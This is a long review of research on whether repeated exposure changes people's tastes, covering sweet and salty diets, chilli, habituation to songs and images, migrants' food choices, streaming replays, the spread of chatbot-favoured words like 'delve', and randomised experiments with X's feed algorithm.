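Public health bodies, including the World Health Organization, advise people to eat fewer sweet-tasting foods, partly on the theory that sweet food creates a sweet tooth. The largest direct test of this theory, *The Sweet Tooth Trial* (Čad, Mars and colleagues, November 2025), found no such effect. It randomly assigned 180 Dutch adults to diets with low, regular or high exposure to sweet taste for six months. The researchers supplied about half of each person's food, of which 7%, 35% or 80% was sweet. The sweetness came from sugar, low-calorie sweeteners, fruit and dairy products. The participants thought the study was about the colour, taste and texture of food, and only 9% guessed its real purpose.

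The researchers prepared six foods and drinks, each at five levels of sweetness. Three were familiar, such as chocolate custard, and three were not, such as tamarind cake. Participants tasted all the samples and rated how much they liked each one from 0 to 100 before the diet, three times during it, and one and four months after it ended. The unfamiliar foods let the researchers check whether participants' liking for sweetness in general had changed.

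The diets had no detectable effect on how much people liked any level of sweetness, how sweet the samples tasted to them, how much sweet food they chose at a buffet breakfast, or their weight. After the diets ended, the low and high groups both went back to getting about 20% of their energy from sweet foods, roughly the same as before the trial. All the food had come from ordinary supermarkets, so people in the high group could have kept buying it.

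One result does look like mere exposure. Liking for the least sweet samples rose over the study in all three groups. The groups ate different diets, so diet can't explain the rise, but everyone had tasted those samples at every visit.

The main weakness is that the diets differed less than the researchers had planned. They wanted the high group to get 40 to 45% of its energy from sweet foods, but that group reported an average of 27%, compared with 21% in the regular group and 14% in the low group. The high group's share was only about twice the low group's, so the trial does not rule out an effect of a much sweeter diet. It also included only adults, most of them women and highly educated, so it can't show how sweet food affects small children.

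The Dutch government paid part of the trial's cost, and the private contributors included the American Beverage Association, the International Sweeteners Association, Cargill and Unilever. Many of these contributors stand to gain if sweet taste turns out to be harmless. The companies could advise the researchers, but only a committee of independent scientists could make binding decisions. The researchers also registered their analysis plan and first analysed the data without knowing which group was which. These safeguards make it hard to bias the analysis, but the modest contrast between the diets still made an effect harder to find.

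Other trials mostly had similar results. In one cited by Čad and colleagues, people who cut their sugar intake for three months began to find low-sugar samples sweeter but not more pleasant, and they returned to their old intake afterwards. In another, six months of less-sweet soft drinks did not change the sweetness people liked best. In *Effects of Non-Nutritive Sweeteners and Sweet Taste Exposure on Weight Management*, Čad, Appleton and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude from three European research projects that neither sweeteners nor sweet diets changed liking for sweetness. Their review is not independent confirmation, since one of the three projects is the Sweet Tooth Trial and one author works for Cargill.

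The exceptions are narrow. Two trials found that long exposure changed people's preferences for sweet solutions, but the test drinks closely resembled the ones they had been drinking. Mura Paroche and colleagues describe a study in which children whose parents had regularly given them sugar water as babies drank more of it at age two than other children did, but no more of a sweetened fruit drink. These children may have learned that water should be sweet, without developing a stronger taste for sweetness.

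One explanation for the contrast with salt is that liking for sweetness is stronger at birth and depends less on learning. Liem and Russell note that three-year-olds reject salted water but enjoy salty foods, which suggests that people learn how salty each food should be. The trials also differed in design, but this is a less likely explanation. A low-sodium diet makes ordinary meals taste less salty, whereas the Sweet Tooth Trial changed how often people ate sweet things and left each product as sweet as before. However, the soft-drink trial did reduce the sweetness of a familiar product, and people's preferred level of sweetness still did not change.

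### Chilli

A liking for chilli is harder to explain than a liking for vegetables or salt, because many people come to enjoy a sensation that hurts. Chilli is harmless, but it irritates the mouth and sets off what Ponzo and colleagues call an inborn warning system.

The psychologist Paul Rozin began studying how people acquire tastes in the 1970s. With Deborah Schiller, he interviewed and tested chilli eaters in the United States and in a village in the Mexican highlands. Young children in the village disliked the burn. Their families gave them small amounts at first and did not force them to eat it. The children also saw everyone older enjoying chilli, and most came to like it within a few years.

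Rozin and Schiller found that people who regularly ate chili were only slightly less sensitive to its burn than other people, and many said they enjoyed the burn itself. The sensation had stayed much the same but their response to it had reversed, whereas in habituation the response only weakens.

Repetition alone does not seem to be enough to create a liking for chilli. The village's pigs and dogs regularly ate scraps seasoned with it, but Rozin found no sign that they preferred these to plain food. He and his colleagues also had great difficulty getting laboratory rats to like chilli. Unlike these animals, people see others enjoying chilli and know that the burn will not harm them. Rozin later grouped chilli with roller coasters and sad films as examples of "benign masochism", the enjoyment of an alarm that a person knows to be false.

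The observations fit this account but do not prove it. Nobody has randomly assigned children to grow up with or without adults who enjoy chilli, and the animals differ from people in many other ways. If the account is right, a listener who finds AI songs unpleasant may need more than repetition to start enjoying them. Friends who like the songs might influence her more than another hundred plays would.

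### How long the changes last

The follow-ups suggest that a child who has learned to eat a vegetable usually still eats it six months later, and the jicama trial found a difference after two years. The child does not need regular servings to keep the taste, although the lasting effect is hard to separate from the child's growing appetite.

It is less certain that changes in salt preference last. Ponzo and colleagues call the shift permanent, but people in the 1982 trial were still on the low-sodium diet when researchers tested them. Čad and colleagues cite research in which preferences followed salt intake up as well as down, so a return to saltier food would probably undo the change. Maruya, Takachi and colleagues (2020), in *Short-Term Effects of Salt Restriction via Home Dishes Do Not Persist*, had 195 people in Japan measure the salt in their soup at home, use a low-sodium seasoning,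 do both, or do neither. The reduction in salt intake after three months did not last through the follow-up, which ran to a year. The trial tracked sodium in urine, which shows how much salt people ate but not how salty they wanted their food to be.

A recommendation system can continue the exposure for as long as someone uses it, so the change it produces doesn't have to outlast the exposure. In this respect, the daily mix is more like a low-sodium diet than ten servings of artichoke. If the listener's taste for AI songs behaves like a taste for salt, it could shift within one to three months, hold while the mix stays the same, and drift back after she leaves the service. If it behaves like a taste for sweetness, she could hear AI songs every day for a year without her liking for them changing.

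## Habituation and loss of interest

Repeated exposure can also make people enjoy things less. The children who ate daikon twice a week were eating less of it by the seventh serving, and most people can name a song they once loved and then overplayed. When the listener starts skipping a song she saved in the spring, the service needs to determine whether her taste has changed or she just needs a break from the song.

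### How to recognise habituation

Habituation, tiredness and a real change of taste look the same at first, so a weakening response is not enough to identify habituation. *Learning in Plants*, an article about the touch-sensitive mimosa, lists the standard features of habituation. The response falls quickly and then levels off, and it falls faster when the stimulus is repeated at shorter intervals. The decline also spreads to similar stimuli. The response returns after a rest (spontaneous recovery) or after a strong new stimulus (dishabituation).

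Dishabituation distinguishes habituation from fatigue. Hearing something different could make a song enjoyable again if the listener had habituated to it, but would not help if her ears were tired. A break from the song can show whether she has habituated to it or her preference has changed lastingly. If she enjoys it as much as she used to after a month without it, her taste for it has not changed.

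Rest may not fully reverse habituation, though. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, which applies these features to rewards, notes that the decline becomes faster or deeper after several rounds of repetition and rest. The listener might enjoy the song again after every break but tire of it sooner each time.

### How fast enjoyment falls

Satiation sets in within a sitting, but hedonic adaptation often takes months or years. It is the fading of the happiness or unhappiness that a change in someone's life brings. Sheldon and Lyubomirsky (2012) cite German research in which people became happier when they married but returned to their earlier level after two years on average. Their own three-month study of 481 students supported their model, in which variety and continued appreciation slow the fading.

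Most measurements of declining enjoyment cover much shorter periods. Curmei and colleagues review four papers that used 100-point scales. Nelson and Meyvis (2008) played songs, and Chugani, Irwin and Redden (2015), in *Happily Ever After*, showed people paintings. Yang and Galak (2015) used pictures from an image search, and Chugani and Irwin (2020) had students choose a sticker and put it on an everyday object.

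| What people experienced | Exposure | Fall in reported happiness with it |
|---|---|---|
| Song | From 10 seconds in to one minute in | 15 points |
| Painting | Three viewings of 15 seconds | About 12 points |
| Picture from an image search | Six viewings of 10 seconds | 1.75 to 7.75 points |
| Sticker | Three days | 4.5 points |

Curmei and colleagues report the larger fall for the pictures with high sentimental value. However, *Sentimental Value* (Martinovich, 2016) gives the opposite main finding for the same research: an object's usefulness may fade with time, but its sentimental value does not. The two labels may have been swapped.

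People also tire quickly of a favourite song when it plays on a loop. Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2011), in *Is variety the spice of life?*, asked 106 people to pick their favourites from a list of 21 songs. Some then heard their top choice nine times and rated it after each play on a 101-point scale. When the plays were back to back, enjoyment fell by what appears to be an average of three points per play, or about 24 points from the first play to the last. With a one-minute gap between plays, enjoyment did not reliably decline.

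### Breaks, variety and finer categories

Breaks can increase enjoyment even when people don't want them. Nelson, Meyvis and Galak (2009), in *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*, showed 87 students an episode of the sitcom *Taxi* with or without its original advertisements. The students then compared it with another sitcom on a scale from −5 to +5, where positive scores favoured *Taxi*. The average was 0.92 with advertisements and −0.90 without. Other students, who only read a description, predicted the opposite.

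To test whether the advertisements had made the sitcom look good by comparison, Nelson and colleagues showed 140 students a short documentary about ducks and the same two advertisements. Students who saw the advertisements before and after the film enjoyed the second half less than the first, with ratings dropping from 4.06 to 3.53 on a nine-point scale. Enjoyment did not drop significantly among students who saw the advertisements during the film. In another experiment, cutting back and forth between two nature films also worked, so the break does not have to be an advertisement.

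Interruptions did not always help. Viewers over 35 seemed to enjoy a cartoon less when an advertisement interrupted it, and interruptions did not increase enjoyment of a fast-paced Bollywood dance scene that people had not tired of in an earlier test. But the younger viewers' mistake is a problem for any system that learns from what people ask for, because a service that followed their stated wishes would remove the breaks and they would enjoy the programme less.

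People can also misjudge how much variety they want. In an experiment by Galak and colleagues, participants heard either their favourite song nine times or a mix of their three favourites. They preferred the mix when the songs played back to back, but preferred the single favourite when there were one-minute gaps. In a second experiment, 70 students each made a playlist of ten pieces of classical music, with two-minute gaps between pieces. Those who chose the whole list in advance picked more different pieces than those who chose as they went along, and enjoyed their lists less. A listener who asks for more variety may therefore get more than she would enjoy, especially if she hears only a few songs a day.

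Satiation also depends on how people think about what they consume. Nelson and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Joseph Redden in which people tired of repeated experiences more slowly when they sorted them into finer categories. Someone who thinks of an evening's music as "piano music" may tire of it sooner than someone who thinks of it as a nocturne, a rag and a film theme. According to ScienceBlog's *How consumers continue enjoying their favorite experiences*, people recover from satiation faster if they recall the variety of similar things they have experienced since. Chugani and colleagues found that people tire more slowly of products that fit an identity they have in mind. If that applies to music, the listener should tire of local bands more slowly when she thinks of herself as their supporter.

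### Wanting more without liking more

People may keep wanting something after they enjoy it less, so boredom may not limit how much they use a service. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed an explanation in 1993, the incentive-sensitisation theory of addiction. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), they write that the brain's dopamine system produces wanting but not the pleasure of liking. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes this system overreact to the drug and to anything associated with it, and the change can last for years after they stop using the drug. Their wanting therefore grows whether liking rises, falls or stays the same.

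The evidence for separating wanting from liking is strongest in animals. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas stopped seeking food, but they still licked their lips when researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. Raising dopamine activity made rats work harder for food without showing more signs of liking it. In people, drugs that suppress dopamine reduce wanting but not liking. In one experiment, cocaine users kept pressing a button for a dose so small that they believed it was a placebo.

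Under the theory, liking need not fall, and often it does not. Robinson and Berridge cite research on people with alcohol use disorder who still enjoy drinking. Other researchers put more weight on habit, weakened self-control or escaping withdrawal. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders*, from August 2026, describes the theory as useful but incomplete because it includes little about frustration, which the paper describes as an influence on motivation.

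Evidence about ordinary media use is weaker. File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in "Liking" and "Wanting"*, surveyed 749 adults about four kinds of substance and ten activities, including social media and television series. People who used something more heavily reported more wanting but not more liking. However, the survey measured wanting by how much willpower people thought they would need to resist, and covered only things they said they had overdone. Each person answered only once, so the results cannot show that heavy use increased the wanting.

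Liking still matters on social media. In *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, liking explained 5.3% of the differences in how much time people spent on social networks, and adding wanting explained another 2.1%. People who reacted more strongly to the networks' logos checked the networks more often and reported more wanting, but not significantly more liking. How often the listener opens the app may therefore reflect her urge to open it more than her enjoyment of the music.

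### How habituation and mere exposure can both be true

Zajonc's participants came to like words and faces over 25 showings, while Galak's came to enjoy their favourite song less over nine plays. The two-factor theory allows for both results, and differences between the experiments help explain when each occurs.

One difference is when people give their ratings. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, point out that people in mere-exposure experiments usually see everything first and rate it afterwards, whereas people in studies of aesthetic fatigue give a rating at each viewing. When the rating comes later, boredom has time to fade while the familiarity remains. Spacing probably matters for the same reason. Zajonc mixed his items together, so other items usually came between two showings of the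 same one, much like the one-minute gaps in the song experiment. Bornstein's finding that exposure had no significant effect when people saw a single item repeatedly also fits this explanation.

Liu and colleagues showed 40 people 40 black-and-white photographs of buildings, twice each, for five seconds at a time, and asked after each viewing whether the photograph was beautiful. Half were ordinary, and half were "defamiliarized" by layering nine exposures into a single blurred image. Participants called 59% of the ordinary photographs beautiful the first time and 57% the second, compared with 30% and then 31% of the layered ones. Neither change between viewings was significant, so the experiment showed neither a mere exposure effect nor fatigue in people's judgements.

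Their brain responses did change. Liu and colleagues measured a slow electrical signal linked to sustained attention and evaluation. From about one second after a photograph appeared, the signal was weaker on the second viewing for ordinary photographs, but not significantly weaker for the layered ones. People may have been losing interest in the ordinary photographs before their judgements showed it. Tiredness could have contributed, because the second viewings all came in the second half of the session, although it should have affected both kinds of photograph. Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary, and a yes-or-no question after only two viewings could easily miss a small change in liking.

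The result fits the idea that complexity delays boredom, since the layered photographs were harder to make out. The fast-paced dance scene, which held viewers' interest without a break, fits it too. Complexity may also explain some of the difference between songs and Zajonc's nonsense words, but not in a simple way, because the favourite song wore out faster even though a song is more complex than a word. Familiarity also adds little to a person's liking for a favourite song, because they already know and like it.

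People may also seek out new things without liking them more. Gustafsson, Francoeur and colleagues (2021), in *Visual exploration in adults*, showed 46 adults five images from one family of fractals or flowers, either once or three times each. They then tracked the participants' eyes as they looked at pairs of new images, one from that family and one from an unfamiliar family. People looked more at the unfamiliar family when they had seen each of the five images three times, but had no clear preference when they had seen each only once. Yet they did not rate entirely new families the highest. Among images they had already seen, they gave 5.9 out of 9 to those from moderately familiar families and 5.1 to those from the most familiar ones.

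New images from the most familiar families did not get lower ratings. People may have tired of particular pictures rather than the whole style, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. If songs work the same way, a generator that never repeats itself could keep a listener interested in a style for a long time. But in *Changing the Tune*, listeners' liking for a musical emotion fell as it was repeated, which suggests that novelty within a style is not always enough.

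### First ratings and stronger stimuli

Because enjoyment often falls with repetition, a service that relies on people's ratings of new items will tend to overestimate how much they will enjoy those items later. People are unlikely to correct for this, since the viewers in the television experiments did not foresee that their enjoyment would fall. The appeal of warm chatbots can also decline with use. A service that offers endless new AI songs could collect only first ratings, which might stay high every day without showing whether the listener would want to keep any of the songs.

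First ratings can instead underestimate the lasting appeal of acquired tastes. Ratings during heavy repetition can also be too low, because the listener may skip a song on its third play in a row and enjoy it again next week. To estimate lasting appeal, a service would need to ask her about the song after weeks of ordinary listening and record how recently she had last heard it.

If a system responds to boredom with louder, faster or more extreme content, people may adapt to it and start to find milder content dull. The system would then have to keep raising the intensity to get the same response. Researchers have proposed that this could happen with recommendation systems, which is plausible, but they have not shown that it does.

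The indirect evidence is mixed. Nautilus' *The Loophole in the Hedonic Treadmill* describes a 1978 study in which lottery winners got less pleasure than their neighbours from everyday things such as eating breakfast. A big win could raise the level of excitement people need, but the researchers interviewed the winners only after they had won, so the two groups may have differed before the win. *Investigating mood-modification, withdrawal, and sensitization in compulsive sexual behaviour* looked for signs of tolerance by showing people sexual material of varying explicitness. People with compulsive sexual behaviour reported more wanting than others, but liking and wanting rose with explicitness in the same way in both groups. There was therefore no sign that the compulsive group needed more explicit material to enjoy it, though a comparison between groups cannot rule out a change over time.

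Feeding trials come closer to a direct test, but their results are mixed. People on low-sodium diets often came to prefer less salt, so the level a person finds ideal can change with exposure. But six months of sweeter food did not make people want more sweetness. Researchers could test the idea for media by randomly assigning people to media feeds that either grow more intense or stay the same, then comparing how much the two groups enjoy the same mild content, immediately and after a break. A difference that disappeared after the break would suggest habituation rather than a lasting change in preference.

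## Observed preference change among migrants, listeners and speakers

Few experiments control what people eat, hear or read for more than a year, so researchers use records of ordinary life to study how preferences change over decades or across whole populations. They look for times when people's surroundings changed for reasons other than their existing tastes, such as a move to another region, the release of a new song or the launch of ChatGPT. These studies provide weaker evidence than randomized experiments because people choose whether to move, which songs to replay and whether to use a chatbot.

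### Migrants' groceries and meals

If someone moves to another region and immediately buys what her new neighbours buy, her earlier purchases mostly reflected what was on sale where she used to live. If she keeps buying differently from them, even though they have the same products and prices to choose from, her past has probably given her different preferences.

Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, matched people's purchases of packaged goods in the United States with a history of where they had lived. When people moved to another state, about 60% of the gap between the two states' typical purchases closed immediately. The remaining 40% took more than twenty years to shrink by half, and experiences from fifty years earlier still had a measurable effect on what people bought.

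The 60% of the gap that closes immediately after a move is weak evidence of a change in taste. A newcomer finds different brands, prices and advertisements, so she may buy differently while ranking the brands exactly as before. The slower change that follows is better evidence, because she has the same shops as her neighbours and differs from them only in her history. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that preferences shaped by past experience explain 40% of the geographic variation in brands' market shares.

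The main weakness of the evidence from migrants is that people choose where to live. Those who moved thirty years ago may also differ from those who moved last year in ways that affect what they buy. A purchase can reflect habit as well as liking, since someone may buy the same coffee for decades without comparing it with anything else.

Atkin (2016), in *The Caloric Costs of Culture*, studied migrants in India, where many families were short of food and a taste for expensive foods could mean eating less. Atkin used national surveys from 1983 and 1987–88, which covered 240,040 households and 169 foods. In about 6% of households, the husband or wife had come from another state. The surveyors visited ten households in each village or city block, so Atkin could compare migrants with neighbours who faced the same prices.

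Migrants' food budgets resembled those of their home state more than their neighbours' budgets did. This effect was about five times as strong when both husband and wife had migrated as when only one had. Even so, migrants' diets on average resembled those of their new state more than those of the old one. For every ten percentage points by which two home states differed in rice's share of spending on rice and wheat, migrants from those states who lived in the same village differed by only about two points. Adaptation is one explanation, though Atkin notes that people's responses to prices could also matter.

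Keeping to familiar foods cost the migrants calories. For the same spending on food, they got 1.6% fewer calories than their neighbours. The gap was 7.2% for couples who had both migrated to a place where their home diet was a costly way to get calories. It shrank with time:

| Migrant households in the comparison | Calorie gap with neighbours |
|---|---|
| All | 1.6% |
| Arrived at least 5 years earlier | 1.1% |
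| Arrived at least 10 years earlier | 0.65% |
| Arrived at least 20 years earlier | None detected |

The surveys visited each household only once, so they cannot show how much a family's diet changed in its first few months.

Migrants choose to move, so they may differ from people who stay. To address this, Atkin compared women who had moved for marriage. More than half of wives had moved to a new village when they married, but only 6% of those had crossed a state border. Households where the wife had crossed a state border got 1.2% fewer calories for their money than households where she had moved within the state. Because both groups of women had moved for marriage, this difference is less likely to come from the kind of person who migrates.

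The gap doesn't seem to arise because migrants didn't know the local foods or how to cook them. If that were the reason, the gap should be small when only the husband had migrated, because women usually bought and prepared the food and a local wife would know what was cheap. Atkin found that the gap was larger in those households than in ones where only the wife had migrated. The decline over the years is harder to interpret because Atkin didn't follow the same families over time. Migrants who never got used to the local food may have gone home, leaving the more adaptable ones in the long-stay group.

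Some tastes persist even when people have strong reasons to change them. Atkin quotes an official inquiry into the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed at least 1.5 million people. The authorities sent large supplies of wheat and millet but had little success persuading people to eat them at home instead of rice, and inspectors found wheat rotting in the stores.

Children in feeding trials accepted a new vegetable after about ten tastings, while migrants take decades to accept new foods. One likely reason is that migrants largely control their own exposure. A family that keeps buying the food it grew up with rarely tastes an alternative ten times.

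### Repeated plays on a streaming service

Streaming services record every play, so researchers can follow a person's interest in a song from the first time she hears it. *Ex2Vec* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2023) used Deezer's records of songs released in August 2022, because listeners were unlikely to know them already. The records ran to December and covered about 52,000 people and 13,700 songs. The study kept cases in which someone had played a song between 5 and 50 times, and counted a play as a sign of interest if the person heard more than 80% of the song.

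They then sorted the cases into four groups by the total number of plays: 5–16, 17–27, 28–38 and 39–50. In every group, people heard most of the song on about 62% of first plays. In the three groups with the most plays, this share rose and then fell, following the inverted U found in laboratory research. The peak was higher in the groups that played the song more. In the group with the fewest plays, the share fell from the start.

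The gaps between plays followed a similar pattern. Except in the lowest group, people returned to a song at fairly steady intervals for a while, and then the intervals grew longer. In their 2022 study, Sguerra and colleagues had found that interest in classic rock declined with each play, with no such rise. Many listeners presumably knew those songs before the listening data began, so any rise would already have happened.

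These curves are weaker evidence for mere exposure than they look, because the listeners chose how often to play each song. Someone who loves a song may play it forty times and someone who is lukewarm only eight, so grouping listeners by total plays partly groups them by how much they liked the song. The higher peaks in the groups with more plays could therefore result from liking rather than exposure. The decline is also hard to interpret, because each sequence ends when the listener gives up on the song, and some loss of interest towards the end is to be expected whatever the cause.

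The data also leave out anyone who played a song fewer than five times, which probably removes most of the people who disliked it. The hypothetical listener, however, started out disliking AI songs. To find out whether repetition would change her mind, a service would have to randomly vary how often it played her new songs, including ones she would not have chosen to hear again.

Even if a listener really does come to like a song more, her older tastes need not weaken. Sguerra and colleagues point out that a person can like both the Beatles and the Rolling Stones, so their Ex2Vec model brings a listener closer to a song she has played without moving her whole taste towards it. By the same reasoning, she could come to enjoy some AI songs and still be just as fond of her favourite singers.

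Five months of records also can't show whether adults' broader musical tastes can still change. A common view is that people settle on their music when they are young. In a 1989 study by the marketing researchers Morris Holbrook and Robert Schindler, 108 people aged 16 to 86 rated excerpts from 28 hit songs released over five decades. On average, they most liked songs that had been popular when they were about 24.

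This suggests that early adulthood matters, but not that taste stops changing afterwards. People may have heard those songs more often than later ones, or associate them with friends and first loves. The researchers also compared people of different ages at one time, rather than following the same people as they aged. Someone can keep a special liking for the songs of their youth and still acquire new tastes at fifty. In the migrant studies, too, early experience had a lasting effect on what people bought, but adults' purchases kept changing for decades.

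### Words that chatbots overuse

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, millions of people began to read text with the same peculiar vocabulary. The best-known example is "delve", which early versions of ChatGPT used far more than people did. Researchers identify such words by giving a model human-written text to polish or continue and comparing its word choices with the original.

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had a GPT model complete half-sentences from news articles and listed the 20 words it most overused in each language. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, these words became 15.1% more common in news text on average, while a comparison set of words that the model used about as often as people did became 4.5% less common. The overused words became more common in 26 languages, including English (25.5%) and German (70.8%), and less common in eight,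 including Persian and Japanese. The increase was concentrated in the most overused words, since the average was only 9.9% for a list of 50 per language.

Juzek suggests that repeated exposure may make these words familiar, easier to process and so more acceptable, which is the fluency account of mere exposure. We can't test this with the news data, because journalists may have used chatbots to write the articles, and the words could then appear without any change in the journalists' own vocabulary. The mix of news sources in the collection also varied from year to year, and Juzek could not correct for that.

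Speech avoids some of this problem. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 talks from machine-learning conferences, and found that chatbot-style words such as "significant" had become more common in both abstracts and talks. However, academics often prepare their talks, and some may use a chatbot to do so, so unscripted conversation is better evidence of people's own habits.

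Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, first found a rise in the use of "delve" across 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, and then studied podcasts. They trained a classifier to recognise spontaneous speech from features such as hesitations and corrections, which left them with 824,634 episodes. They estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by using a synthetic control, a combination of other words whose use had followed the same trend before November 2022.

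The table compares that estimate with the share of episodes containing "delve" in two periods. The first is 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the second is the last six months of the data, which end in April 2026.

| Podcasts | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

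In sports podcasts, the share was 7% below the estimate in the first period. Elsewhere, other words rose along with "delve". Of the 36 words that early GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, and the change was statistically credible for 13 of them. Some, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", remained more common after "delve" had fallen back.

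Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a more moderate and selective shift. They collected 1,326 episodes of 17 conversational podcasts, mostly about science and technology, with equal numbers from each podcast before and after 2022. On average, 20 words that chatbots overuse became about 23% more common, while their synonyms rose by a statistically insignificant 3%. Fourteen of the words became more common, but only five of these rises were significant on their own. The other six became less common, including "realm" and "crucial", which fell significantly.

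Anderson and colleagues estimated that the use of "delve" rose by 47%, close to the 44% that Yakura and colleagues found in the same kind of podcast. But the word appeared only about 80 times in Anderson and colleagues' 22 million words, too few for the increase to be statistically significant. Their smaller collection also depended heavily on one programme, the *Lex Fridman* podcast, which supplied about a fifth of the words before 2022 and nearly a third afterwards.

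Anderson and colleagues leave open whether chatbots caused the change. They note that many of these words were already on the rise before ChatGPT, so chatbots may have learned a growing fashion and then amplified it. A simpler explanation for the rise of "align" is that podcasters had started to talk more about AI alignment. In the ten languages with longer news records, Juzek also found hints of a slow rise before 2022.

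Yakura and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's release caused the rise. Their synthetic control accounts for the earlier trend, and they repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in various earlier months. For the 28 earlier dates whose follow-up period ended before the real release, the favoured words showed almost no acceleration, so an existing trend is unlikely to explain the podcast results. The analysis does not show which speakers had used a chatbot, and some probably picked up the words from other people.

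### Whether using a word shows a preference for it

A person can say "delve" because she likes the word, because she thinks it sounds clever, or because it came to mind first. Podcast transcripts do not show which reason applies. Anderson and colleagues suggest that words may enter people's speech through repetition even when they do not match the speaker's preferences.

Yakura and colleagues tried to measure preference more directly with an experiment. They had 496 people play a game in which an AI partner described pictures and the participant guessed which picture it meant. The researchers secretly told the AI to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random for each participant. When participants then described the pictures aloud, they used the AI's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time.

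People often copy a partner's words to help the two understand each other, so participants next described new pictures without the chatbot, after three minutes of unrelated puzzles. They still used the AI's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. When they then had to choose which of the two words they preferred for a picture, they picked the AI's word 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the chatbot had no influence. Only 15 people had noticed anything unusual about the chatbot's vocabulary.

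The last result comes closest to a change in preference, since participants saw both words and could have picked either. But they had just spent several minutes hearing and saying one of them, and that word may have come to mind more easily. The experiment also took place in a single session, so the effect might have disappeared by the next morning. Few people have a strong preference between "mug" and "cup", so the result is better evidence that exposure can determine which of two almost equally liked options people choose than that it can reverse an established preference.

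Speakers later used "delve" less, perhaps because they decided to avoid it once newspapers and social media had made it famous as a sign of AI writing. If so, many of them had been using the word out of habit, without wanting to sound like a chatbot.

Another possible explanation is that people had less exposure to "delve" because OpenAI's newer models use it much less. Less exposure alone should return the word to its old level, whereas its use in podcasts fell below the level expected without ChatGPT. However, when Yakura and colleagues had newer models edit human-written text, the edited versions used "delve" less than the originals, and this could also have pushed the word below its old level. The estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT also becomes less reliable as the years pass.

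### Decades, months and minutes

The three kinds of evidence suggest very different speeds, partly because they measure different things.

| What changed | Early change | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Brands that US migrants buy | About 60% of the gap closes at once | Half of the rest takes more than 20 years |
| Food that Indian migrants eat | Not measured | Calorie gap fades over 10 to 20 years |
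| Interest in a new song | Rises over the first plays, among people who keep playing it | Falls again within a few dozen plays |
| Use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts | Up 44% within 18 months | Below the expected level about three years after ChatGPT's release |

Part of the difference comes from how established the preferences already were. A listener has no history with a new song, and a speaker gives up little by saying "delve" instead of "explore". A migrant's taste in food has formed over years of meals, and a spouse often shares it. If the listener's preferences change in the same way, she could come to like a particular AI song within weeks, while her attachment to the music she grew up with might take decades to fade.

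People's control over their exposure probably matters too. A migrant can walk past the local brand every week and never try it, but people who read a chatbot's answers do not choose its vocabulary, and almost nobody in the experiment noticed it. The daily mix falls in between, because the listener can skip a song, but only after it starts playing.

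## Field experiments with recommendation feeds

A music service or social media feed chooses what to show people partly based on what they chose before, so its records alone cannot show whether it changed their tastes. Suppose the listener's mix contains more AI songs in December and she skips fewer of them. The logs could look the same whether the songs changed her taste or she warmed to AI music for other reasons and the service followed her. People also pick many of the accounts they see, and *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* warns that this selection could explain many of the reported links between social media use and attitudes.

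Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning feeds at random. The groups should then be alike on average at the start, so the feed is the likely cause of any clear difference between them at the end.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The best evidence that an ordinary commercial feed can shift people's views comes from X, formerly Twitter. In July 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). At the time, X let people choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts, hid some, and added posts from accounts they did not follow.

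The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

Before the study, 1,206 of these people had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one, which was the default. The study therefore tested the effect of switching the algorithm on for the first group and off for the second. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with positive numbers for more engagement or more conservative views.

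| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All policy and news questions combined | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
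| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Following conservative accounts | +0.17 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18 | −0.01 (not significant) |

An effect of 0.12 standard deviations is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the algorithm would have the more conservative views about 53% of the time. The change could still be noticeable on single questions. For example, people who switched to the algorithm were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky positively. The effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, since Democrats' views hardly changed.

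Participants' party loyalty did not change measurably. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which might take much longer than a few weeks to change.

### Why switching off did not undo the effect

The switch-off group was three times as large as the switch-on group, so an equal and opposite effect would have been easier to detect in the larger group. Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasted because the algorithm had changed whom people followed.

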